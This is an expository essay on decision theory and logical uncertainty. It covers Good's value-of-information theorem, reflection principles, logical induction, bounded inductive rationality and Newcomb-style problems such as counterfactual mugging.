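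The right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is the average of the values that the agent's best act will seem to have after thinking. The proof needs M a second time to show that this average is the value of thinking first by the agent's *present* credences. Conditional on the later credences being $p$, the agent's present credences agree with $p$, so the act the agent would then choose has the same expected value under both.

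This last step needs more than the equality of averages. The mathematician who had no idea how often true conjectures look true to them planned to end with credence 0.9 or 0.1 in $A$, each equally likely, which averages to their present 0.5. But M fails under the weights that made their judgment nearly always wrong, and thinking before guessing then leaves them worse off.

Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) distinguishes three principles that philosophers have called "reflection". One requires the present credence to lie within the range of possible later credences, another requires it to equal their average, and the strongest is M.

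### A bet that thinking makes worse

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in $A$, and a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ is true costs 0.6. Buying it now is worth 0.1. If thinking will move the credence to 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chance, and M holds, the agent should think first. They will buy the ticket in one case and decline it in the other. But suppose the agent expects to end with 0.65 or 0.45:

| | Possible later credences | Average | Value of the ticket at the higher one | Think, then choose |
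|---|---|---|---|---|
| M holds | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| M fails | 0.65 or 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the second case, free thought reduces the value of the decision from 0.1 to 0.025.

The figure of 0.025 comes from valuing the ticket by the credences the agent will have later. Neth values later choices by present credences, which seems right, since the present agent has to decide whether to think. The value of thinking first then depends on what the agent believes their later credences would indicate. If they believe their later credence in $A$ will have nothing to do with whether $A$ is true, then half the time they will buy a ticket they now value at 0.1. Thinking first is therefore worth 0.05, which is still less than the 0.1 from buying at once.

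But suppose that $A$ has a probability of 0.9 if the agent ends with 0.65, and 0.5 if the agent ends with 0.45. Half the time, the agent will then buy a ticket they now value at 0.3, so thinking first is worth 0.15. M fails because thinking will leave the agent too cautious, but thinking is still worthwhile because the agent will be able to tell the good cases from the bad ones.

So a violation of M does harm in some decisions, but not necessarily in all. If the ticket cost 0.68, this agent would buy it now for an expected gain of 0.02, but would decline it after thinking, whatever they concluded. In general, a violation means that in some case the agent will price a bet differently from how they now think it should be priced in that case. Someone can then offer them a bet that counts only in that case, at a price between the two, and they will make what they now regard as the wrong choice.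 *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* accordingly treats the value of information as one of the grounds for accepting principles like M.

### What M requires of a calculation

If an agent is certain that they will end with a particular credence in a statement, M requires them to have that credence already. Skyrms writes, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Someone who is sure that another week's work will convince them of a conjecture should be convinced now. Thinking can therefore be useful only to an agent who is unsure what they will conclude, and Skyrms concludes that the results of a computation must be uncertain at the start.

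For Savage's bettor, the computation of the remote digit could end in ten ways, each leaving the bettor certain of a different digit. The bettor has credence 0.1 that the digit is 7, so by M they must have credence 0.1 that they will become certain it is 7. But if the bettor makes no mistakes, the result of the computation is as fixed as the digit itself, and nine of the ten outcomes are impossible. The bettor needs coherent credences over personally possible worlds, and those worlds must now describe the bettor's future credences as well as the digits of pi.

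M does not guarantee that coherence. The player with credence 0.05 in each of the ten digits might also have credence 0.05 in each of the ten endings. These weights add up to 0.5 rather than 1, so they do not form an average and Jensen's inequality does not apply. A logically omniscient player satisfies M, but calculating does not change their credences.

Skyrms also draws the converse lesson that an agent who thinks they may change their mind is not certain. Suppose a mathematician is about to check a proof they have just finished. They think there is a 5% chance of finding a gap, which would leave them with credence 0.5 in the theorem, and otherwise they will be certain of it. Their credence before checking should be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. An agent who satisfies M in this way keeps some doubt for as long as they think a check might reveal a slip, so they can still correct a wrong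 answer by conditionalizing, unlike the agent who became certain of one.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) state a similar requirement for pure calculation. It applies to an algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that may fall short of proof. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty square roots from √101 to √120. Before any arithmetic, the algorithm should estimate each digit at 4.5 and the sum at 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate of the sum to 90.5. A 0 would have lowered it to 85.5, and a 9 would have raised it to 94.5. The average over the ten possible digits is 90, so the expected next estimate equals the present one. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78. It was predictable at the start that 90 was probably wrong, but not whether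 it was too high or too low.

### Sure loss and learning experiences

The betting argument for M extends the one for conditionalization. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 in $A$ and expects to end with 0.8 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average is 0.65, so M fails. A bookmaker who knows only this sells the agent a ticket on $A$ now and buys it back after the agent has thought. The bookmaker also buys from the agent, for 0.15, a ticket that pays 0.30 if they end with 0.8:

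| | Agent ends with 0.8 | Agent ends with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket on $A$ for 0.70, sell it back later | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Sell the ticket on ending with 0.8 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Agent's total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The agent considers each price fair when they accept it, but loses 0.05 either way, the gap between their present credence and the average of their later ones. When the later credences do average to the present one but M still fails, the bookmaker can use tickets that are refunded unless the agent ends with a particular credence.

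Skyrms reports that M is necessary and sufficient for avoiding such losses, at least when there are finitely many sets of later credences and the agent will know which one they have. It is sufficient because, under M, the later credences are today's credences conditional on which set the agent ends up with. A bookmaker who waits can then arrange only what they could have arranged today with conditional bets, and those bets can't cause such losses for an agent whose credences today are coherent.

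It doesn't follow that everyone should satisfy M. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to stop him believing that the rocks are dangerous. His present credence in the danger, conditional on his later credence falling below 0.1, is still much higher than 0.1. This violates M, but it would be absurd for him to lower his present credence to match. He does better to avoid hearing the song, and to make sure that he cannot steer if he does hear it.

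Huttegger replies that a sure loss shows that the agent gives two different prices to bets that are equivalent by their own standards. It doesn't follow that they should remove the inconsistency by changing their present credences, or that they should remove it whatever the consequences. Ulysses does have this inconsistency, since he expects his later credences to be irrational. On this view M distinguishes the changes of credence that an agent can regard as learning from those they can't. An agent who violates M cannot also believe that they are about to form their credences in a rational way, and Huttegger explicitly includes the case in which the agent is just going to think. A mathematician who expects to be exhausted by midnight, and to find bad arguments convincing, is in the same position as Ulysses.

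Huttegger also gives an argument that does not involve bets. Take the agent who will end too cautious, with a credence of 0.65 when they now think 0.9 would be appropriate and 0.45 when they now think 0.5 would be. By their present credences, their future credences have an expected inaccuracy of 0.2025, measured by squared distance from the truth. This would fall to 0.17 if they moved to 0.9 whenever their thinking led to 0.65, and to 0.5 whenever it led to 0.45. They can make this correction using only the conditional credences they already have. Huttegger proves that the credences that minimise expected inaccuracy in this way are always those that satisfy M.

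This suggests that an agent with a known bias could correct for it in the same way as for slips in arithmetic, by treating the conclusion they reached as evidence and asking what it indicates. But the agent then has to know how their conclusions relate to the truth, and Skyrms's version of the theorem had seemed not to require that knowledge. Huttegger's framework also requires that the agent can already express everything they might come to have a credence in, so it excludes a mathematician who has considered only two rules for a sequence and then thinks of a third.

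### Trust without a track record

M describes an agent who trusts their future thinking, but it doesn't justify that trust. Christiano and colleagues point out that an algorithm could meet their version of the requirement "by fiat", by returning its present estimate whenever it is asked to estimate its later one. A person can similarly declare that they expect further thought to leave their credences unchanged on average, which takes no effort and does not improve their reasoning.

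Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a requirement on the algorithm's actual errors, which must average zero over some range of problems and be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. One of their test problems is to estimate the expected product of several random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that computing a linear estimate that meets this requirement is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No one knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A limited reasoner can thus easily claim to satisfy M when it can't feasibly make its actual errors meet the requirement, although some algorithms do come to satisfy it approximately if they reason for long enough.

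There is also direct evidence that reasoning can violate M. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had language models reason step by step about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of academic papers, and used another model to rate the credence expressed at the start and at the end. Under M, the starting credence should not predict the direction of the change, but the models tended to move further towards the side they had started on. Overly cautious starting credences would produce the same pattern, but on questions with known answers, a stronger tendency was associated with less accurate conclusions. A reasoner that knew it had this tendency could not expect its later credences to average to its present one.

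Even if an agent sincerely satisfies M, the guarantee holds only relative to their own credences. If they believe their intuition is right 90% of the time when it is really no better than a coin toss, they can satisfy M and still end up worse off by reflecting, much as the player in the cup game lost by trusting a random metal detector.

Skyrms shows that an agent who satisfies M at every stage of an endless inquiry is certain that their credences will eventually converge, but this too is only the agent's forecast. Demski's troll could keep a credence swinging forever by choosing which proofs to show, though an agent who satisfied M would have to assign this probability zero beforehand.

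### Always accepting one more free thought

Skyrms's agent never acted because it always accepted one more free experiment, and free thought can have the same result even where M holds. Suppose that choosing after $n$ rounds of thought is worth $n/(n+1)$ to an agent, and never choosing is worth 0. Choosing at once is worth 0, choosing after one round 0.5, after two rounds about 0.67, and so on towards 1. Each further round is free and raises the value of choosing. An agent who always takes another round never chooses and gets 0, which is worse than choosing after one or more rounds.

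Skyrms therefore asks that an agent evaluate a strategy for deliberating as a whole. The whole strategy must be free, and the risk of never reaching a decision counts as a cost. For the agent who expects to end with credence 0.9 or 0.5, thinking raises the value of the ticket decision from 0.1 to 0.15. But if they have a probability $\delta$ of getting stuck and buying nothing, independent of everything else, thinking first is worth only $0.15(1-\delta)$, so they should do it only if $\delta$ is below 1/3. Skyrms's own cases of getting stuck involve a demon who predicts what the agent will choose, but ordinary indecision has the same effect. One solution is to set a time limit and a default choice for when it runs out.

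The strategy as a whole must also satisfy M, which rules out deliberating in a way designed to produce a favoured result. Suppose someone with credence 0.7 in a conjecture resolves to keep looking for arguments until their credence reaches 0.9. If they have probability $x$ of reaching it, the average of their final credences is at least $0.9x$. M requires that average to be 0.7, so $x$ can be at most 7/9 (about 0.78). If they feel sure of reaching 0.9, they cannot treat the confidence they gain as something learned, even if each argument is sound.

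The endless case would cause no problem if an agent could complete infinitely many rounds of thought in a finite time. Their credences would then settle, and Skyrms shows that choosing by the settled credences has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once. An agent who cannot do this has to decide when to stop thinking, and cannot work that out from M alone.

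## Reasoners whose guarantees hold only in the long run

It is easier to assume that a reasoner satisfies condition M than to find an algorithm that comes to satisfy it because of the way it reasons. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does so approximately. The algorithm gives a credence to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these credences day by day as it computes. Hacking had allowed people to doubt an implication until they knew of a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what their credences should be before then.

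### Credences as market prices

In their model, a share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.7 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 70 cents. Each day, a *deductive process* adds to a list of proved theorems, and programs called *traders* place orders that depend on the prices so far. A trader must be *efficiently computable*, meaning its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The size of its orders must also change continuously with the prices.

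To value a trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These assignments play the role of Pettigrew's personally possible worlds. A trader *exploits* the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these assignments on any day, while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

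Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem was proved on day 100, the trader would have risked less than \$50 before then, and would gain 50 cents every day after that. A logical inductor therefore has to raise the price. This requirement is weaker than de Finetti's, which made it incoherent to give any probability to the sixth digit of pi being something other than 2. A logical inductor only has to withstand bets that a program can find in limited time, and it may lose some money as long as the total stays bounded.

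Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price a logical inductor gives each sentence, which is its credence in that sentence, converges, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. This holds whatever order the theorems arrive in, so a troll who follows a computable strategy cannot keep the credence swinging forever. The limiting prices are also coherent.

Other results concern the prices before anyone has a proof. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, however long its proof is. If each day's set of sentences provably contains exactly one true sentence, the prices in the set approach a total of 1. The price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1 for ever more remote digits of pi, provided that no efficient strategy can predict the digits, even using the market's prices. The reasoner thus comes to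 have roughly the credences that Savage's bettor needed.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm combines all efficiently computable traders into one firm. It numbers the traders and makes copies of each with different loss limits. The copy of trader $k$ that can lose at most $b$ dollars has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the firm. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's combined order can gain almost nothing.

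A small case shows why such prices exist. Suppose two traders trade one sentence with price $p$. The first orders $2(0.9-p)$ shares and the second orders $0.3-p$, where a negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.4 of a share and the second sells 0.4. The firm's net trade is zero, so it gains nothing whether the sentence is true or false. With many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, because the orders change continuously with the prices. The algorithm approximates these prices closely enough that the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, or less than \$1 in total.

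If some trader could exploit these prices, one of its copies with limited losses could too. That copy has a fixed positive weight in the firm, and the other copies' weighted losses total at most \$2. The firm's possible gains would then be unlimited, but they are always below \$1, so no trader exploits the prices.

### Trust in later prices

The language can describe computer programs, so it contains sentences about the reasoner's own later prices. Let $X_n$ be a quantity between 0 and 1 with a unique value, such as the output of a long computation. Let $E_n(X_n)$ be its expected value on day $n$, which the reasoner works out from the prices of sentences such as "$X_n$ is greater than 1/2". The theorems about later prices have these conditions:

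- The deductive process eventually settles everything that follows from a consistent theory strong enough to represent computable functions.
- A program can efficiently write down the definitions of $X_1, X_2, \dots$, though not necessarily their values.
- The later day $f(n)$ comes after day $n$, and a program can work out which day it is in a time bounded by a fixed power of $f(n)$. For example, $f(n)$ could be $2^n$.

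Write $a_n \approx b_n$ if the difference between $a_n$ and $b_n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem on *expected future expectations* is

$$E_n(X_n) \approx E_n\big(E_{f(n)}(X_n)\big).$$

For sentences $\phi_n$ with prices $P_n(\phi_n)$, it becomes the theorem of *no expected net update*:

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx E_n\big(P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big).$$

The reason is roughly the same as in the betting argument for M. Suppose a share in $\phi_n$ costs 40 cents, and a contract that pays the share's price on day $f(n)$ costs 50 cents. A trader can buy the share, sell the contract and keep 10 cents. On day $f(n)$, the trader sells the share for exactly what they owe on the contract. If such gaps kept recurring, the trader's profits would grow without limit.

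M requires more than equal averages, and so does the next theorem. Let $w_{f(n)}$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient program computes as a continuous function of the prices up to day $f(n)$. Then

$$E_n\big(X_n\, w_{f(n)}\big) \approx E_n\big(E_{f(n)}(X_n)\, w_{f(n)}\big).$$

The weight can single out the cases in which the later prices have some feature, and the present and later expectations must agree there too. The *self-trust* theorem applies this idea to later prices above a threshold $p_n$. Let $I_n$ be 0 if $P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ is at most $p_n$ and 1 if it is above $p_n + \delta_n$, with a straight line in between, where the positive numbers $\delta_n$ and the thresholds are also efficient to compute. Let $1(\phi_n)$ be 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. Then, up to an error that vanishes,

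$$E_n\big(1(\phi_n)\, I_n\big) \;\ge\; p_n\, E_n(I_n).$$

Roughly, supposing that its later credence in $\phi_n$ will be above 0.95, the reasoner's present credence in $\phi_n$ is at least 0.95.

The gradual threshold is necessary because the exact form of M fails for some sentences. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 0.5". If the price will be exactly 0.5, $\phi_n$ is false, so the present credence in $\phi_n$ conditional on the price being exactly 0.5 should be 0, but M would require 0.5. A logical inductor's price for $\phi_n$ approaches 0.5 so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 0.5 it will fall on.

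### An approximate form of Good's inequality

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not make decisions. Critch's *Logical Induction* slides list the value of information among the theories that the result could help to refine. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, uses the paper's results to obtain an approximate form of Good's theorem.

Suppose that on day $n$ an agent with a logical inductor's credences faces a choice between $m$ acts, where $m$ is the same every day. Act $j$ has utility $U_{n,j}$, between 0 and 1, and the sequence of utilities meets the conditions above. The agent can choose now or wait until day $f(n)$ at no cost. Choosing now is worth $\max_j E_n(U_{n,j})$. If the agent waits, the best act will then seem to be worth

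$$L_n = \max_j E_{f(n)}(U_{n,j}).$$

By the theorem on expected future expectations, the agent's present expectation of each act's later value is the act's present value, up to a vanishing error. $L_n$ is provably at least as large as each of these later values. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that when an inequality of this kind provably holds for every $n$, it comes to hold approximately for the reasoner's expectations. Since the number of acts is fixed, a single error $\varepsilon_n$ that tends to zero can cover all of them:

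$$E_n(L_n) \;\ge\; \max_j E_n(U_{n,j}) - \varepsilon_n.$$

This corresponds to the use of Jensen's inequality in Skyrms's proof. Skyrms then used M again to show that the value the later choice will *seem* to have is also its value by the agent's present credences. The published theorems do not justify this second step for an agent who simply picks the act with the highest expected value. That rule is discontinuous, because a tiny change in price can switch the choice from one act to another.

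The step can fail. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the price of this sentence tomorrow will be below 0.5". The agent chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and a guaranteed 0.5. They can choose today or tomorrow, and they take the ticket if the ticket and the 0.5 look equally good.

| Tomorrow's price | $\phi_n$ | Choice tomorrow | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | True | Certain 0.5 | 0.5 |
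| 0.5 or above | False | Ticket | 0 |

For large $n$, today's credence in $\phi_n$ is also close to 0.5, so either option is worth about 0.5 today, while waiting is worth about 0.25.

A slightly less decisive rule solves the problem. Give the best act a weight of 1, and give an act whose expected value is $x$ below the best a weight of $1 - x/\delta$, or 0 if that is negative. Then divide the weights by their total and use them as probabilities for a random choice. If three acts seem to be worth 0.700, 0.695 and 0.680, and $\delta$ is 0.01, their probabilities are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These weights change continuously with the prices, so the theorem with weights applies, provided that no two decisions share a deadline. The agent never picks an act that seems more than $\delta$ worse than the best. If $S_n$ is the payoff from waiting and then choosing in this way with $\delta = \delta_n$,

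$$E_n(S_n) \;\ge\; \max_j E_n(U_{n,j}) - \delta_n - \varepsilon'_n,$$

where $\varepsilon'_n$ is another error that tends to zero. The agent can let $\delta_n$ shrink to zero as well, so the expected loss from waiting vanishes. In the example with the ticket, the two options will look almost equally good tomorrow. The agent will choose each about half the time, and waiting is worth about 0.5, the same as choosing today.

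In the digit game, the derivation favours waiting, as it should. On day $n$, the player can either guess the $2^n$th decimal digit of pi or wait until day $2^n$ to answer. If the digits are unpredictable in the sense above, any guess is worth about 0.1 on day $n$. By day $2^n$, a program has had time to compute the digit, and the player's probability for the correct answer is close to 1. For large $n$, the player already expects this on day $n$, so waiting is worth about 1, a gain of about 0.9 over guessing immediately.

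So far the guarantee is only the agent's own forecast, as it was for Skyrms. But a logical inductor's forecasts must also be right on average when it gets enough feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average difference between expected and actual values tends to zero if the decisions are far enough apart for a program to work out the payoffs from each before the next arrives. This applies to the payoff from waiting minus the payoff from choosing at once by the same gradual rule. The expected value of that difference is at least zero, up to a vanishing error, so its *actual* long-run average is at least zero too. The agents who trusted a random metal detector or a useless intuition had no such guarantee. But the gaps between decisions would have to be enormous, because working out the payoff from waiting includes working out the reasoner's later prices.

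Without feedback, even sensible credences can look bad for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of pi. Someone who cannot predict the digits should have credence 0.5 in each statement. But if the statements in the block of 1,000 are true, at least 90% of all statements up to the end of that block are true.

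### How long the long run is

None of this protects the agent on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's credences on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days cannot give a trader unlimited profits. The error in the inequality could therefore be large on the day of an important decision.

One also cannot calculate in general how long to wait for good credences. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below 1, such as 0.99, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for higher and higher levels, whether the price is too low after the named day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence stays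 below some level short of 1. But logicians have proved that no program can decide provability for a theory strong enough to represent computable functions, so no program can name these days.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. Each additional unrelated sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

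Even with a faster algorithm, Savage's bettor would still have a problem, because there is only one digit to bet on. MacFie argues that a standard based on limited computing cannot apply to a single question, because some very short program prints the correct answer and no other response could be better. The standard can only assess a method of answering many questions, so to use it the bettor has to treat the digit as one of a series. MacFie points out that the choice of series is partly subjective.

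### Learning from experience what calculation is worth

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* also offers no guidance on single decisions. According to the paper, no theory can determine the odds at which people should bet on Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about sums of primes. The paper instead describes an agent who faces a series of decisions and learns which options to take, without first having to form credences about mathematics.

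One reason for avoiding credences is that expected utility requires a value for every option, including those the agent will not take. In one of the paper's examples, the first option pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew what both options were worth would know which one they were about to take, and would then prefer the other. The paper reports that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's credences fails for related reasons. Choosing at random can fix this, as it did in the derivation above, but the paper's authors do not think rationality should require it.

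Their agent chooses an option in each round and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

- *No overestimation.* In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards on average.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation. Over these tests, the total rewards must fall short of the total promises by an amount that grows without limit.

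Suppose each round offers a choice between a known amount $x$ and a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. The hypothesis "take $x$, expect $x$" is always right, so the agent may reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least $x$. If the agent cannot predict the digits, following the hypothesis "take the digit, expect 0.49" yields about 0.5 on average, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and every other number below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of $x$ and 0.5 on average. If $x$ is 0.6, it has to take $x$ almost every time. A logically omniscient agent would compute the digit instead, but an agent that cannot compute it cannot follow that policy.

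To build such an agent, the paper uses an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The agent does what the highest bidder recommends. The winner's account loses the promised reward and gains the actual one. No hypothesis can bid more than its account holds, but every account receives a small allowance. In the paper's example, the first hypothesis on the list receives $1/n$ in round $n$, which comes to about 14.4 over a million rounds. If it promises 0.9 and delivers 0.1 on average, the allowance covers about 18 failures. The allowances never run out, so the agent never stops testing, but the average reward lost per round to testing falls to zero.

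Calculation can be one of the options. Suppose that in each round of the digit game the player can either guess at once or spend 0.2 to compute the digit, which always leaves 0.8. The hypothesis that recommends computing and predicts a payoff of 0.8 is then always correct, so the player must average at least 0.8 per round in the long run. The player does not have to work out the value of computing beforehand, and so avoids the regress of thinking about whether to think.

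But this is not a version of Good's theorem, because it gives no reason in advance to expect that free calculation will help. The agent learns by trying whether a calculation helps, and would learn to avoid one that did harm. A game program of this kind could learn to search less deeply in games where deeper search leads to worse moves. The agent also aims only at the reward in the present round and ignores what a calculation might contribute to later ones.

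The method takes much less computation than the logical induction algorithm. If the hypotheses can use a certain amount of time in each round, the agent needs only slightly more. The paper also proves that, except in trivial cases, the same amount is not enough, so a reasoner of this kind can only test hypotheses that take less time to compute than its own choices.

### Choosing which calculation to do

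The inequality for logical inductors is about waiting while the reasoner thinks in general, rather than doing a particular calculation. Someone choosing which calculation to do with a spare hour needs to know how much the result of one computation would reveal about another.

In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, TsviBT (2016) proposes measuring this with a predictor, an algorithm that gives probabilities for the outputs of computations. One gives the predictor the result of computation $X$ and sees how much its probabilities for computation $Y$ change. For example, let $X$ and $Y$ be unrelated, difficult computations, each with output 0 or 1, and let $Z$ be 1 if their outputs differ and 0 if they agree. If all four combinations of outputs are equally likely, then by the usual measure of information, $Y$ alone carries none about $Z$. But a predictor given $Y$ can use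 all its time to work on $X$, and might reach a probability of 0.8 for the correct value of $Z$. Learning $Y$ is useful because it leaves less to calculate, and the same is true of learning half the combination of Halpern and Pass's safe.

TsviBT doubts that the proposal works as it stands. A predictor with enough time computes $Z$, so nothing else appears to be informative about $Z$. Limiting the time doesn't easily fix this, because a predictor with more background knowledge needs longer to take it into account, and may use that time to compute $Z$. The measure also depends on which predictor one chooses. Good's likelihoods already depended on the agent, but these also depend on how long the agent has to think.

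Even with settled likelihoods, the most informative calculation may not be the most useful, because it could reveal a great deal about an act that the agent would never choose. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) works out exactly when the two standards agree for a program that runs several internal computations before a single final choice. It builds on 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated each computation as an act with its own value. Later research in this tradition stressed that a computation may be worthless alone but valuable for what it makes possible. Suppose the agent wins 1 for guessing $Z$, and can learn $X$ and $Y$ one at a time but has no time to work on either unaided. Either result alone leaves the guess worth 0.5, while both together raise it to 1, so an agent who takes only steps that are valuable by themselves would never start.

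Looking further ahead makes the evaluation harder. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies decisions made over several stages and measures information by the largest gain in utility it could bring. Computing this measure for perfect information is NP-complete, even if the decision-maker never forgets anything. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and no one knows a fast method that works in every case.

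## When the decision to calculate affects the outcome

Good's theorem compares making the same choice with and without the new information, so it requires that learning leave the choice itself unchanged. Striking a match to test it violates this requirement because it uses up the match. Computing a digit of pi doesn't change pi, but it does change the person who computes it, and their payoff may depend on what someone else expects them to do.

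### A free look in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. An experimenter has already tested the player's psychology and put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the player would take that box alone. Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes.

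Richard Jeffrey's theory of choice, now called *evidential decision theory*, weights the outcomes of an act $A$ by the agent's credences conditional on doing $A$:

$$V(A) = \sum_i \Pr(K_i \mid A)\, V(A \,\&\, K_i).$$

Taking one box is then worth 0.9 × \$1,000,000 = \$900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 = \$101,000. *Causal decision theory* uses unconditional credences in the states, because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. On that theory, taking both boxes is always worth \$1,000 more.

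In Skyrms's example, the experimenter also offers a free look inside the opaque box and warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidential decision theorist who looked would know what the box held and would take both boxes for the extra \$1,000. But taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so by their present credences looking first is worth \$101,000. Taking the opaque box unseen is worth \$900,000, so they should refuse to look. Good's proof does not apply, because it uses the same $\Pr(K_i)$ for every act.

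A causal decision theorist would take both boxes with or without the look, so the look is worth nothing to them but does no harm. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory generally, even if an act and a state fix only the chances of the consequences $C_j$. This requires two conditions for every result $e_k$:

$$U(C_j \,\&\, A \,\&\, K_i \,\&\, e_k) = U(C_j \,\&\, A \,\&\, K_i),$$

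$$\Pr(C_j \mid A \,\&\, K_i \,\&\, e_k) = \Pr(C_j \mid A \,\&\, K_i).$$

The first equation means that the result does not change how much the agent values any consequence. The second means that the agent learns from the result only which state obtains, and nothing more about what an act would lead to in that state.

All this also applies to calculation. If the experimenter used a published program and the player has a copy of their own test answers, the player can calculate the prediction instead of looking in the box. An evidential decision theorist has the same reason to refuse to calculate it as to refuse to look.

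Schwarz doubts that Skyrms's argument succeeds even for causal decision theory, and gives a counterexample. A reliable predictor has put \$1 in a black box if she expected the player to look out of the window to check for rain. If not, she has put \$2 in a white box. The player thinks both predictions equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box, which has an expected value of \$1. If they look, they infer that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which has an expected value of only \$0.50 by their credences before looking. The weather is irrelevant, so the example would work equally well if the predictor had predicted whether the player would do a sum on scrap paper.

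Looking out of the window is a *symptomatic act*, meaning it is evidence for a state it does not cause. *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990) shows that causal decision theorists may have reason to avoid free observations of this kind, but never if they can control their future choices. A player who could bind themselves to take the white box would lose nothing by looking.

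### A bet on a digit with a predictor

Suppose a player thinks a remote digit of pi is equally likely to be even or odd. A predictor who knows the digit offers a bet. If the digit is odd, she asks the player for \$100. If it is even, she pays the player \$10,000, but only if she judges that they would have paid her had it been odd. She makes this judgment after the player has decided whether to calculate the digit and whether to commit to paying, and she is always right.

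| | Digit even | Digit odd | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to paying, without calculating | +\$10,000 | −\$100 | \$4,950 |
| Calculate, then maximise expected utility | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |

A player who has found that the digit is odd knows that paying \$100 will bring them nothing, so they refuse. The predictor foresees this and pays nothing when the digit is even. Committing to pay is better if her accuracy is above 50.5%, assuming she is equally reliable about people who would pay and people who would not.

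Calculating does no harm if the player commits to paying beforehand, because the bet is then still worth \$4,950. The loss comes from calculating while remaining free to act on the answer.

Good's proof assumes that an act and a state together determine the utility. But here, the payoff when the digit is even also depends on what the player would do if it were odd. In the proof's table of contributions, committing to pay is worth 5,000 in the "even" row and −50 in the "odd" row. An informed agent chooses the best entry in each row separately, so it chooses 0 over −50 in the "odd" row. That choice also reduces the 5,000 in the "even" row to 0, so no agent can obtain the sum of the row maxima.

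We could instead include the predictor's judgment in each state. The payoffs would then depend only on act and state, but the states would no longer be independent of the acts. The state in which the digit is even and she expects payment has probability 0.5 if the player commits, and 0 if they calculate without committing.

The same loss occurs if the predictor tosses a coin and the player can see how it landed before choosing. This version is called *counterfactual mugging*, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 2009 post by Nesov. It makes sense to ask what the player would have done if the coin had landed the other way, because it could have. But an even digit of pi could not have been odd, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that no one has a satisfactory method of reasoning from a false mathematical supposition. It is unclear which laws of logic the supposition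 breaks, or what else would then be different.

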